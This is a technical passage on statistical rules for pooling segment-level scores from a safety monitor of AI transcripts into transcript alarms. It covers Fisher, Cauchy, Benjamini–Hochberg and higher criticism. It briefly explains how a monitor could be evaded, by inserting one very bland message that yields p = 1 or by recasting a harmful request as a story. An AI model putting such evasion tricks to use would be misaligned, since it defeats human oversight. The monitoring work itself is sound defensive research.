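Fisher's rule works best when evidence accumulates across many segments. A benign segment adds 2 to the sum on average, so 1,000 of them add 2,000, with a standard deviation of 63. The strong segment in the running example has a p-value near 0.0000003 but adds only about 31, as much as fifteen or sixteen benign segments, because the logarithm compresses extreme p-values. That is 29 more than a benign segment would add, and the threshold is 150 above the benign average of 2,000. The sum reaches the threshold only if random variation adds the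 other 121, which happens about 3% of the time.

Stouffer's rule takes its name from a study of American soldiers, which described the method in a footnote, according to the *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007). Benign scores in the running example are already standard normal, so each z-score equals the raw score and Stouffer's rule amounts to taking the mean again. On a real monitor the two can differ, because ranking converts a skewed distribution of raw scores into a normal one before the scores are added.

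When all segments share one null distribution, the highest score has the smallest p-value. Using the smallest p-value is then equivalent to using the maximum score, and has the same 77% detection rate for the strong segment.

The Cauchy and harmonic-mean rules are averages too, but of numbers that grow roughly in proportion to 1/p. Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, chose their formula because it turns a benign p-value into a standard Cauchy variable. This distribution is bell-shaped, but extreme values are so common that it has no mean. An average of independent standard Cauchy variables is also standard Cauchy, so the 1% threshold is 31.8 for ten segments or ten million. The harmonic-mean threshold also barely depends on length. Wilson (2019), in *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests*, gives 0.0094 for ten p-values and 0.0090 for a thousand.

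For small p, tan((0.5 − p)π) is almost exactly 1/(πp). One small p-value among 1,000 can therefore push the Cauchy average past 31.8 on its own if 1/(1000πp) is greater than 31.8, or p is below 0.00001. The smallest-p rule has practically the same cut-off, and the Cauchy rule also detects the strong segment about 77% of the time. Wilson concedes that the harmonic mean may be no improvement for "needle-in-a-haystack" problems. *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests* (Gui, Jiang and Wang, 2023) proves that for normal scores that are not perfectly correlated, these averages and the smallest p-value raise the same alarms in the limit as the permitted false-alarm rate goes to zero.

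At 1% the Cauchy and smallest-p rules still differ somewhat. Two segments with p = 0.00002 contribute 15.9 each to the Cauchy average and together just reach the threshold, though neither would trigger the smallest-p rule. With twelve moderate segments such combinations are common, and the Cauchy rule detects about 67% of these transcripts, compared with 59% for the smallest p-value. Gui and colleagues likewise found in simulations that the gains were largest when many of the p-values carried a signal. On the 150 faint segments the Cauchy rule detects about 5%, no better than the smallest p-value. The main reason to use heavy-tailed averages is that they tolerate correlated scores, but the scores in the running example are not correlated.

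Fisher's rule, the harmonic mean and the smallest p-value are special or limiting cases of one rule. Fang, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Heavy-tailed distribution for combining dependent p-values with asymptotic robustness*, sum 1/p^η over all segments, where the user chooses η > 0. The rule approaches Fisher's as η approaches zero, is the harmonic mean at η = 1, and depends only on the smallest p-value as η grows without limit. The exponent η works much like the temperature in softmax pooling.

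### What p-values near 1 do

Most discussion of these rules is about small p-values, but a long transcript also contains p-values close to 1, from segments that look unusually harmless. The rules differ greatly in how they treat these large p-values.

| Contribution of one segment | p = 0.000001 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 27.6 | 9.2 | 1.4 | 0.02 | 0 |
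| Stouffer | 4.75 | 2.33 | 0 | −2.33 | −∞ |
| Cauchy (before averaging) | 318,310 | 31.8 | 0 | −31.8 | −∞ |
| Harmonic mean (as 1/p) | 1,000,000 | 100 | 2 | 1.01 | 1 |

The smallest-p rule ignores high p-values. Under Fisher's rule, a segment with a p-value of 1 lowers the sum by only 2 compared with an average benign segment, and the effect under the harmonic mean is also tiny. Under Stouffer's rule, a p-value of 0.99 exactly cancels one of 0.01. The Cauchy rule has the same symmetry but gives extreme p-values far larger scores, so one segment with a p-value of 0.999999 can cancel the strongest evidence in the transcript.

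Rank-based p-values make this worse because they can equal 1. A segment that scores below the whole calibration set has p = 1, which makes the Cauchy average minus infinity whatever the other segments contain. With 9,999 calibration segments, this happens in about 9% of benign transcripts of 1,000 segments. An attacker who knew the rule could try to switch off the alarm by adding one very bland message.

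Fang and colleagues replace every p-value above 0.99 with 0.99, so that no segment contributes less than −31.8. The benign distribution is then no longer exactly Cauchy, so the developer has to recalculate the threshold. This fix suits a monitor with finely graded scores, but not one that gives most segments its lowest possible score, as a prompted monitor answering in whole numbers may do. All of those segments have p = 1, since every calibration score is at least as high. Fisher's sum would then also be far below 2,000 on benign transcripts, and the chi-squared threshold would almost never raise an alarm. For such a monitor, the developer has to set the threshold from pooled values measured on benign transcripts, not from a formula.

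### The best rule for a known pattern of harm

If a developer knew exactly how benign and harmful segments score, the best pooling rule would be to raise an alarm when the likelihood ratio of the whole transcript is high enough. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no other rule with the same false-alarm rate detects more harmful transcripts.

Raising an alarm on a possible set of scores increases the false-alarm rate by the probability of those scores when the transcript is benign, and increases the detection rate by their probability when it is harmful. The likelihood ratio is the second probability divided by the first, so it measures how much detection each set adds per unit of false-alarm rate. With a 1% limit on false alarms, detection is highest when the monitor raises alarms on the sets with the highest likelihood ratios first, until the false-alarm rate reaches 1%.

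Let each segment of a harmful transcript be harmful with probability e, independently of the others. Scores for benign segments have density f₀, and scores for harmful segments have density f₁.

1. In a benign transcript, a score s has density f₀(s).
2. In a harmful transcript, it has density (1 − e)·f₀(s) + e·f₁(s).
3. Dividing the second by the first gives 1 − e + e·L(s), where L(s) = f₁(s)/f₀(s) is the segment's own likelihood ratio.
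4. Because the segments are independent, their ratios multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

pooled score = log(1 − e + e·L(s₁)) + … + log(1 − e + e·L(sₙ)).

In the running example, where harm shifts a normal score by μ, the segment's likelihood ratio is L(s) = exp(μs − μ²/2).

When every segment is harmful, e is 1 and each term is μs − μ²/2, which is linear in s, so the best rule is exactly the mean. When e is below 1 but the shift μ is small, L(s) is about 1 + μs. Since log(1 + x) is close to x for small x, each term is about e·μ·s, and the best rule is close to the mean.

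Rare, strong harm gives a very different curve. With e = 0.001 and μ = 5, a score of 0 contributes −0.001, a score of 3 contributes 0.01, a score of 4 contributes 1.0, a score of 5 contributes 5.6, and a score of 6 contributes 10.6. Almost all benign scores fall in the flat part of the curve, so the highest score in the transcript practically determines the sum. The best rule is therefore close to the maximum and detects the strong segment at most slightly more often than the maximum does, at about 77%.

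The other two cases are in between. For the twelve moderate segments, the curve starts to climb steeply at a score of about 3, and the best rule detects roughly 93%, slightly more than averaging the twelve highest scores. For the 150 faint segments, a score of 3 contributes 0.72 and a score of −3 contributes −0.15. Low scores have less weight because 85% of the segments in this transcript are benign, and a low score from one of them means little. The mean gives high and low scores equal weight and detects 93%. Fisher's rule also gives high scores more weight and detects about 97%, practically the same as the best rule.

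The formula also shows why harmless-looking segments should not carry an unlimited penalty when harm is rare. No segment can contribute less than log(1 − e), which is about −0.001 when one segment in a thousand is harmful. This limit is appropriate because a request for a nerve agent is just as dangerous when it appears among a thousand bland messages.

In practice, L can be computed from a classifier's output q. If q is a well-calibrated probability of harm for a population that is half harmful, then L = q/(1 − q). But the rule also requires e, and it assumes that future harmful segments will score like the ones used for calibration. An attacker who rewrites a request as a story changes f₁, and nobody can measure f₁ for an attack that has not happened yet.

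### Why no rule is best against everything

The lemma implies that the best rule ranks transcripts by their mean segment score when harm is spread over every segment, but almost by their maximum when only one segment is strong. These rankings disagree, so no single rule can be best in both cases.

In a related result from 1954, the statistician Allan Birnbaum concluded that any combination rule that always treats lower p-values as stronger evidence is optimal for some pattern of harm. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017) worked out these patterns for the standard rules in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*. Stouffer's rule is optimal when all scores are normal with the same shift. Fisher's is optimal when every p-value has a density proportional to p^(a − 1), with a between 0 and 1, which concentrates them near zero.

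The smallest p-value is exactly optimal only for an odd pattern, in which one p-value is unusually small and all the others are spread evenly between it and 1. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy conclude that the rule "seems very difficult to justify in practice". That verdict is too harsh for monitors, because the rule is so close to optimal for one strong segment among 1,000 that the difference hardly matters. Being optimal for some pattern is also a weak reason to choose a rule, since *Karl Pearson's meta-analysis revisited* (2009) points out that some combinations are optimal only for very unrealistic patterns.

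*On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (Fang, Chang and Tseng, 2022) restates a result from the 1970s that Fisher's rule is asymptotically optimal among combination rules. The result applies to a fixed number of experiments with ever larger samples, so the evidence in each affected experiment grows without limit. Transcripts don't meet these conditions, because each segment has only one score and the number of segments grows instead. In that setting, Fisher's rule can miss 97% of transcripts that contain a glaring segment.

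### Running two rules on one budget

A developer who doesn't know which pattern to expect can run two rules and raise an alarm if either one fires. Setting each rule's transcript false-alarm rate to 0.5% keeps the combined rate at or below 1%, because the combined rate cannot exceed the sum of the two, whether or not the rules tend to fire on the same benign transcripts.

Splitting the 1% this way between Fisher's rule and the smallest p-value raises the score a single segment must exceed from 4.26 to 4.42, and Fisher's threshold from 2,150 to 2,167. The table compares the combined rule with the single rules, each given the full 1%. The figures are approximate except in the rows for Stouffer's rule and the smallest p-value.

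| Pooling rule | One strong segment | Twelve moderate segments | 150 faint segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stouffer (the mean) | 1.5% | 10% | 93% |
| Fisher | 3% | 38% | 97% |
| Smallest p-value (the maximum) | 77% | 59% | 5% |
| Cauchy | 77% | 67% | 5% |
| Fisher and smallest p-value, 0.5% each | 72% | 60% | 95% |
| Likelihood ratio, pattern known | 77% | 93% | 97% |

Splitting the budget lowers detection by five percentage points on the strong segment and two on the faint ones. That is a small loss, given that either rule alone almost completely misses one of the two cases. The loss is small because the benign distributions fall off quickly at these levels, so halving the budget moves each threshold only slightly. The pair still does poorly on the twelve moderate segments. It detects barely more than the smallest p-value alone and far less than the best rule would, because neither rule in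 the pair suits harm of that kind.

Adding more rules weakens each one and requires more calibration data. With ten rules, each would have a budget of 0.1%, and the smallest p-value would detect the strong segment only 60% of the time. It would also need about a million calibration segments, because its cut-off would be one in a million.

Instead of using a fixed split, one can combine the p-values of the two pooled numbers. Fang, Chang and Tseng did this with Fisher's rule and an adaptive version that combines only the smallest p-values, including however many give the most significant result. In their simulations, the ordinary rule was strong when most p-values carried a signal, and the adaptive one was strong when few did. They merged the two with a truncated Cauchy average. If both rules give a p-value of 0.008, a fixed split raises no alarm at the 1% level because neither value is below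 0.005. The plain Cauchy average is also 0.008, so it does raise an alarm. If one rule gives 0.005 and the other 0.5, the Cauchy average is about 0.01, the same as the split's adjusted p-value (twice the smaller value).

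## Multiple-testing corrections and the questions they answer

All the pooling rules so far test only whether anything in a transcript is harmful. After an alarm, reviewers also want to know which segments to read, and whoever monitors a whole day's traffic must decide which transcripts a person should review. Statisticians use a different error rate for each of these tasks, and a threshold that keeps one error rate low can leave another very high.

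| Question | Error rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Is anything in this transcript harmful? | Global-null error | Chance that a wholly benign transcript raises an alarm |
| Which segments are harmful? | Familywise error rate | Chance that at least one flagged segment is benign |
| Which of today's transcripts deserve review? | False discovery rate | Expected share of flagged transcripts that are benign |

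In a wholly benign transcript, the global-null error and the familywise error are the same, because any flag is a mistake. They differ when a transcript contains some harm. An alarm on the transcript is then correct whichever segment triggered it, but flagging any benign segment is still a familywise error.

### Five procedures on ten p-values

Suppose a transcript has ten segments with these p-values, in ascending order:

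0.0040, 0.0051, 0.0060, 0.022, 0.024, 0.13, 0.31, 0.48, 0.72, 0.90.

Five of the p-values are below 0.05, but a benign transcript of ten independent segments has a 40% chance of at least one that low. The procedures below correct for this. The example uses an error level of 5% because at 1% none of the procedures would detect anything in this list. A segment passes if its p-value is at or below the limit in its row.

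| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Šidák limit | Holm limit | Simes and Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0040 | 0.0050 | 0.00512 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0051 | 0.0050 | 0.00512 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.0060 | 0.0050 | 0.00512 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.0050 | 0.00512 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.0050 | 0.00512 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.0050 | 0.00512 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

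Bonferroni's correction divides the 5% by the number of segments. With ten segments, each is tested at 0.5%, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, even if the scores are correlated. The correction flags one segment here.

Šidák's correction assumes independence and finds the limit t by solving (1 − t)^10 = 0.95 exactly. This raises the limit to 0.00512, just enough to flag the second segment. The gain rarely matters much, since for 1,000 segments at the 1% level, Šidák's limit is only 0.5% higher than Bonferroni's.

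Holm's procedure goes through the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit of 5% divided by the number of segments not yet flagged, which is ten, then nine, then eight. It stops at the first p-value above its limit, which here is the fourth, so it flags three segments. The looser limits still keep the familywise error rate at or below 5%. Suppose b segments are benign. Until the procedure flags one of them, all b are unflagged, so the limit is at most 5%/b. The chance that any of the b benign p-values falls that low is at most 5%.

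Simes's procedure tests only the global null and flags no segments. It rejects if the kth smallest p-value, p₍ₖ₎, is at most k × 0.005 for at least one k. The p-value for the whole transcript is the smallest value of 10 × p₍ₖ₎/k, which here is 10 × 0.0060/3 = 0.020. Bonferroni's version uses only the smallest p-value and gives 10 × 0.0040 = 0.040. Simes's is lower because three small p-values together are stronger evidence than one.

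The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses the same limits to flag segments. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is within its limit, then flags the k segments with the smallest p-values. Here it flags five, including the fourth, whose p-value is above its own limit. The procedure chooses the longest list whose estimated share of false flags is at most 5%. At a cut-off of 0.024, ten benign segments would produce 0.24 p-values that low on average, and five are that low here, so the estimated share is 0.24/5 = 4.8%. This guarantee is weaker than Holm's because it allows some of the flagged segments to be benign.

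### Benjamini–Hochberg as a transcript alarm

If a developer runs Benjamini–Hochberg on a transcript's segments and raises an alarm whenever it flags any of them, the alarm is equivalent to Simes's test. Benjamini–Hochberg flags at least one segment exactly when at least one p-value is within its own limit, and Simes's test rejects the global null under the same condition.

The false discovery rate is the average share of flags that are false, with the share counted as zero when there are no flags. In a benign transcript every flag is false, so the share is 100% if anything is flagged and 0% otherwise, and its average is the probability of flagging anything. A developer who sets a 10% false discovery rate, thinking that one bad flag in ten is tolerable, therefore gets false alarms on up to 10% of benign transcripts.

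At a 1% transcript false-alarm rate, Simes's test detects the strong segment in the running example 77% of the time, the twelve moderate segments about 61% and the 150 faint ones about 5%, almost the same as the maximum. The limits grow too slowly with k to help with faint segments. To trigger an alarm at k = 100, a transcript would need a hundred p-values of 0.001 or less, and the diluted transcript has only two or three on average.

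Running the procedure once on all of a day's segments causes a different problem. Suppose one agent goes badly wrong and produces 900 obviously harmful segments in one transcript. A 10% false discovery rate then allows 100 false flags, and each could be in a different benign transcript. A reviewer would have to open 101 transcripts to find the one that is harmful, even though 90% of the flags are correct. If people review whole transcripts, the false discovery rate has to be calculated over transcripts rather than segments.

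### Counting harmful segments without naming them

Between raising an alarm and naming the harmful segments there is an intermediate task, which is to estimate how many there are. A method called closed testing does this in three steps:

1. Test every possible group of segments, at the 5% level, for the hypothesis that the whole group is benign.
2. Reject a group only if the tests also reject every larger group that contains it.
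3. Find the largest group that survives. The number of segments outside it is a lower bound on the number of harmful segments.

The guarantee depends only on the test of the group containing all the benign segments in the transcript. That test wrongly rejects the group at most 5% of the time. When it does not reject the group, the largest unrejected group is at least as large as the number of benign segments, so the bound cannot exceed the true number of harmful segments.

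With Fisher's rule as the test, the list of ten p-values gives a lower bound of four harmful segments, with 95% confidence. The seven highest p-values have a Fisher sum of 23.9, just above the limit of 23.7, so that group is rejected. Every other group of seven or more is also rejected, because the evidence against it is stronger. The group of the six highest is not rejected, since its sum is 16.2 and the limit is 21.0. The procedure cannot identify any individual segment as harmful, because even the one with p = 0.0040 belongs to a group that is not rejected, together with the five highest p-values. Holm's method identifies three harmful segments on the same list but cannot establish that there is a fourth.

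Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, recommend using closed testing this way in fields such as genomics, where researchers pick out promising findings for further study. The user chooses any set of findings, and the procedure returns an upper bound on how many are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate only for its full list, so if a reviewer reads only the entries that look most interesting, the share of false ones among them can be well above the target. *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2016) explains that because closed testing bounds hold for all sets at once, an analyst can study the data before choosing a set. For example, a reviewer who notices that an agent's behaviour changed in the last hundred segments of a transcript could then ask for a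 bound on those segments.

A transcript of 1,000 segments has 2^1000 groups, far too many to test. But for many rules, it is enough to check the hardest group of each size, the one with the highest p-values, as in the example above.

*Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (Magnani, Sesia and Solari, 2026) combines closed testing with rank-based p-values. One example compares five new scores with only seven benign ones. Four of the five are higher than all seven, but with so few benign scores their p-values are 0.125, and Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% flags nothing. Closed testing shows with 95% confidence that at least two of the five are outliers, and that at least one of the three highest is an outlier.

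Their method also chooses the classifier and test by trying several of each on separate tuning data and keeping the pair that gives the highest bound. In their main experiment, they looked for simulated signals of new particles among 10,000 particle collisions, using 1,000 ordinary collisions for calibration. They allowed a 10% false-alarm rate and computed 90% lower bounds.

| True outliers among 10,000 | Detected, Simes | Detected, Fisher | Detected, test chosen from data | Median bound, Simes | Median bound, Fisher | Median bound, test chosen from data |
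|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 7% | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 0% | 15% | 16% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 4% | 68% | 69% | 0 | 65 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 54% | 97% | 98% | 12 | 579 | 624 |
| 1,500 | 88% | 100% | 100% | 272 | 994 | 1,094 |

Simes's test did so badly because the outliers here were numerous and individually weak. Even the better tests needed outliers to make up about 5% of the data before they gave a useful count. When Magnani and colleagues replaced the tuning step by trying every combination on the test data and reporting the best result, they falsely detected outliers in 47% of the datasets that had none. A developer who tries several pooling rules on the same transcripts and keeps the one that performs best makes the same mistake.

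The bounds can be far below the true count. In the running example, closed testing with Stouffer's rule at 99% confidence would typically establish only about 17 of the 150 faint segments, though Bonferroni's correction at the 1% level would usually flag none. Segments of a transcript are also often dependent on one another, unlike the collisions.

### Base rates and alarm precision

Suppose a monitor checks a million transcripts a day, of which 100 are harmful. It detects 80% of the harmful ones and has a transcript false-alarm rate of 1%.

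- True alarms: 100 × 0.80 = 80.
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999.
- Precision, the share of alarms that are true: 80/10,079 = 0.8%.

Reviewers would read about 126 transcripts for each harmful one they found. At five minutes per transcript, reviewing the day's alarms would take 840 hours, or full-time work for 105 people.

If the monitor caught all 100 harmful transcripts, precision would rise only to 1.0%. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 7.4%. Precision also depends on how common harm is. On a test set that is half harmful, the original monitor would have a precision of 98.8%. A developer therefore cannot calculate precision from the detection rate and false-alarm rate alone, because neither changes with the mix of traffic. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), for example, reports those two rates.

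*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes this problem in computer security. Its example is a small office network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so two records in 100,000 are evidence of an attack. Even a detector that catches all of them needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With the same false-alarm rate and a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the share falls to 58%. Axelsson believed that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all, even if there were few enough to investigate. His numbers were assumptions, but the same calculation applies to any rare event.

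### A false-discovery target for the review queue

Controlling the false discovery rate controls precision. Bates and colleagues motivate the rate with a similar case, in which someone must check each financial transaction that an automated system labels as possible fraud. Each check costs money, so it makes sense to limit the share of checks spent on legitimate transactions. They also prove that Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate when applied to rank-based p-values, but only on average over possible calibration sets.

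To apply Benjamini–Hochberg to a review queue, a developer pools each transcript's scores into one number, ranks that number against benign transcripts to get a p-value, and runs the procedure on the day's million p-values. With a 10% target for the false discovery rate and 80 true alarms, the queue could contain only about nine false ones. That would require a per-transcript false-alarm rate of about one in 112,000, roughly 1,100 times lower than in the example.

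This has two drawbacks. The ranking would need at least 112,000 benign transcripts for calibration, and the p-value limit tightens as harm becomes rarer. On a day with a single harmful transcript, Benjamini–Hochberg would flag it alone only if its p-value were at most one in ten million.

Lowering the false-alarm rate also means missing more harmful transcripts. At a transcript false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, the maximum detects the strong segment in the running example 27% of the time, down from 77% at a 1% rate. The mean detects the 150 faint segments 32% of the time, down from 93%. If all 100 harmful transcripts had one strong segment, the maximum would find 27 of them and raise ten false alarms, so the queue would be short and mostly accurate but would omit the other 73 harmful transcripts.

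A monitor's overall ranking of transcripts is a poor guide to how it performs at such low false-alarm rates. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites PrefixGuard, a system that builds monitors for unfinished agent runs, as evidence that strong ranking need not produce useful first alerts when false alarms must be rare. Another approach is to keep the looser threshold and rank the alarms so that human reviewers can spend their time where it is most useful. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) ranks a monitor's alarms this way but suppresses none of them, because a high rank does not guarantee that an alarm is safe to dismiss.

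### Severe and mild harms need separate targets

The false discovery rate counts all discoveries equally, which is a serious flaw when a monitor looks for both spam and bioweapons. A queue of 1,000 alarms might contain 900 correct ones about spam and 100 false ones about bioweapons. The queue meets a 10% target even though every bioweapons alarm is false, because the easy spam detections offset the errors about a more severe harm.

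Combining categories can also hide real findings. Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous inference*, reanalysed brain scans that compared six dyslexic children with six others at 15,443 locations. With a 10% target for the whole brain, Benjamini–Hochberg found 198 significant locations, 189 in the front half and nine in the back. When he analysed the halves separately, he found 281 in the front and none in the back. The combined analysis had missed locations in the front and reported nine in the back that the data from that half alone did not support.

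Separate analyses don't help unless each category also has the right null distribution. Most of the 198 locations were in a band where even the unremarkable values were higher than elsewhere. When Efron compared the locations around the peak of that band only with one another, none stood out. Similarly, a developer who ranks benign conversations about computer security against ordinary chat will fill the security queue with false alarms.

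Two pooling rules have to split one false-alarm budget, but each category can have its own false-discovery target without splitting an overall one. If 10% of spam alarms and 10% of weapons alarms are false, then 10% of all alarms are false. Efron shows that this holds approximately for Benjamini–Hochberg as long as each category has a reasonable number of discoveries. He suggests at least ten expected discoveries for a usable estimate of the rate.

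The most severe harms will often be too rare to reach that number. With five real weapons requests in a million transcripts, a 10% target would require p-values of about one in two million. Using the same target for every harm would also put the strictest threshold on the harm that is worst to miss. It is better to set each harm's target by how serious a miss would be. A developer might accept 125 false alarms for every real weapons request, but not for every piece of spam.

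## Detecting rare and weak signals: higher criticism and its limits

Of the three harmful transcripts in the running example, the one with twelve moderate segments is the hardest to detect with the rules described so far. But it contains unusually many fairly high scores, and a rule can test for that by counting them.

### Counting high scores

Take a cut-off of 3.09, which one benign segment in 1,000 exceeds. A benign transcript of 1,000 segments has one such score on average, and the number of them follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare independent events. The probability of five or more is

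1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) = 0.0037.

A moderate segment exceeds 3.09 if its random part is above 0.29, which happens 38.6% of the time. The twelve moderate segments therefore contribute 4.6 high scores on average, and the 988 benign ones contribute about one more. The total reaches five in 71% of these transcripts. Counting has a false-alarm rate of only 0.4%, yet it detects more transcripts than the maximum, which detects 59% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and far more than the mean, which detects 10%. Lowering the cut-off to 3.02 raises counting's false-alarm rate to 1% and its detection rate to 80%.

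The difficulty is choosing the cut-off. The table shows three counting rules, each with a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

| Cut-off | Scores needed for an alarm | One strong segment | Twelve moderate segments | 150 faint segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.26 | 1 | 77% | 59% | 5% |
| 3.02 | 5 | 4% | 80% | 20% |
| 1.20 | 140 | 1% | 8% | 82% |

The first row is the same test as the maximum. Each cut-off suits one kind of harm, so a developer who does not know which kind to expect has no good reason to prefer any of them. The exact value matters less, since any cut-off between about 2.9 and 3.6 detects 77% to 81% for the twelve moderate segments if the number of scores needed for an alarm is adjusted to match.

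### Scanning every cut-off

Higher criticism removes the choice by trying every cut-off and keeping the one at which the excess of high scores is most surprising. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey. *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) retells a story he used in a 1976 course at Princeton. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud to find 11 significant at the 5% level, but a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

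Tukey proposed testing the whole collection by asking how far the number of significant results is above its expected value, in standard deviations:

(number significant − expected number) / standard deviation.

The psychologist's value is (11 − 12.5) / √(250 × 0.05 × 0.95) = −0.44. Tukey suggested treating a value of 2 or more as meaningful, which would have required at least 20 significant tests.

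Donoho and Jin extended this from the single 5% level to every level up to some limit. For a transcript, the calculation has four steps:

1. Convert each score to a p-value and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. For the kth smallest, p₍ₖ₎, compare k, the number of segments with p-values that low, with n·p₍ₖ₎, the number expected in a benign transcript.
3. Divide the difference by its standard deviation: (k − n·p₍ₖ₎) / √(n·p₍ₖ₎·(1 − p₍ₖ₎)).
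4. Take the highest value over all k up to a chosen share of n, such as half. Raise an alarm if it exceeds the threshold.

Suppose the six smallest p-values in a 1,000-segment transcript are these:

| k | p₍ₖ₎ | Expected in a benign transcript | Standardised excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 0.0006 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.0009 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
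| 6 | 0.0012 | 1.2 | 4.4 |

If the remaining p-values are unremarkable, the higher-criticism score is 4.4. The smallest p-value is ten times the cutoff for an alarm based on the maximum, but six values this low in one transcript are rare.

One of Donoho and Jin's motivating examples was detecting a biological attack early, when symptoms are slightly more common than usual in a few places and nobody knows which. They wanted to detect it before any one place had a very high rate of symptoms.

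### Instability at the smallest p-values

Whether 4.4 is high enough depends on how the score behaves in benign transcripts. The plain version of higher criticism has a weakness at extreme cut-offs. It divides by the standard deviation, which makes sense when the count is roughly normally distributed, but at these cut-offs the expected count is far below one and the distribution is far from normal.

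For example, about 1% of benign transcripts with 1,000 segments contain a p-value of 0.00001 or less by chance. The expected number of values that low is 0.01, so a single one has a standardised excess of (1 − 0.01)/√0.01 = 9.9. A transcript with five p-values at or below 0.0006 has a standardised excess of (5 − 0.6)/√0.6 = 5.7, although only about one benign transcript in 2,500 has that many. Higher criticism therefore ranks the first transcript above the second, even though the second is much stronger evidence of a real signal.

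Donoho and Jin show that the part of the score due to the smallest p-value exceeds a large number t with probability about 1/t². A 1% false-alarm rate therefore requires a threshold of about 10, so the transcript in the table above, which scores 4.4, raises no alarm.

Their remedy is to ignore cut-offs below p = 1/n, which is 0.001 here. The alarm threshold then falls to about 4, so the transcript with a score of 4.4 raises an alarm. But a segment that scores above 3.09 now adds only one to the count, however extreme its score, which is a serious drawback for monitors.

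The Berk–Jones statistic, proposed in the 1970s, deals with the problem differently. It also compares the observed count with the expected count at every cut-off, but replaces the standardised excess with

n × [ t·log(t/p₍ₖ₎) + (1 − t)·log((1 − t)/(1 − p₍ₖ₎)) ], where t = k/n,

and it counts only cut-offs where t is greater than p₍ₖ₎. When k is small compared with n, this is close to k·log(k/λ) − (k − λ), where λ is the expected count. The formula approximates how unlikely the count is on a logarithmic scale, and remains sensible when λ is tiny. The lone p-value of 0.00001 gets 3.6 and the five p-values get 6.2, which is the right order.

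The next table adds these rules to the running example, again at a 1% false-alarm rate. The figures for higher criticism and Berk–Jones are approximate.

| Pooling rule | One strong segment | Twelve moderate segments | 150 faint segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 77% | 59% | 5% |
| Higher criticism, all cut-offs | 77% | 70% | 5% |
| Higher criticism, no cut-off below p = 0.001 | 3% | 75% | 75% |
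| Berk–Jones | 60% | 80% | 85% |
| Fisher and smallest p-value, 0.5% each | 72% | 60% | 95% |

Plain higher criticism has such a high threshold that only the extreme cut-offs influence it, so it behaves like the maximum but performs slightly better. The restricted version handles the other two cases but does poorly on the strong segment. Berk–Jones is the most consistent of the five and never falls below 60%. Donoho and Jin proved that it matches higher criticism in very large samples but still considered higher criticism better in important ways. In this calculation, with 1,000 segments and a 1% false-alarm rate, Berk–Jones does better. A developer mainly worried about one catastrophic request would still do better with the maximum, or by splitting the allowed false-alarm rate between the maximum and Fisher's rule.

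### The detection boundary

The case for higher criticism rests on a theorem about harm that is both rare and weak. In the theorem's model, benign scores are standard normal and harmful scores are shifted upwards, as in the running example. Both the share of harmful segments and the size of the shift depend on the length n of the transcript:

- share of harmful segments = n^(−b), with b between 1/2 and 1
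- shift = √(2r·log n), with r between 0 and 1.

A higher b means harmful segments are rarer, and a higher r means their scores shift more. The limits on b and r make detection difficult. When b is above 1/2, fewer than √n segments are harmful, too few to show up in the average. When r is below 1, the shift is smaller than √(2 log n), which is roughly the highest score in a benign transcript, so a typical harmful segment does not stand out either.

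The mathematician Yuri Ingster had already worked out exactly when detection is possible. Reliable detection requires r to be above a boundary that depends on b:

- b − 1/2, when b is between 1/2 and 3/4
- (1 − √(1 − b))², when b is between 3/4 and 1.

Above the boundary, a transcript's likelihood ratio separates harmful from benign transcripts almost perfectly as n grows. Below it, even the best pooling rule has a false-alarm rate and a miss rate that add up to 1 in the limit, which is no better than raising alarms at random. This is true even if the developer knows the number of harmful segments and the size of the shift, so only better scores can help.

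Above the boundary, the likelihood ratio requires b and r as inputs and can fail if their values are wrong. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary without either input, which is its main theoretical advantage.

The maximum's boundary is (1 − √(1 − b))² for all b. From b = 3/4 upwards, this is the best possible boundary, so when there are no more than about n^(1/4) harmful segments, the maximum is as good as any rule in this sense. Higher criticism improves on the maximum only between b = 1/2 and b = 3/4. Donoho and Jin also showed that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, used as an alarm, has the same boundary as the maximum, and that Fisher's rule fails throughout the region.

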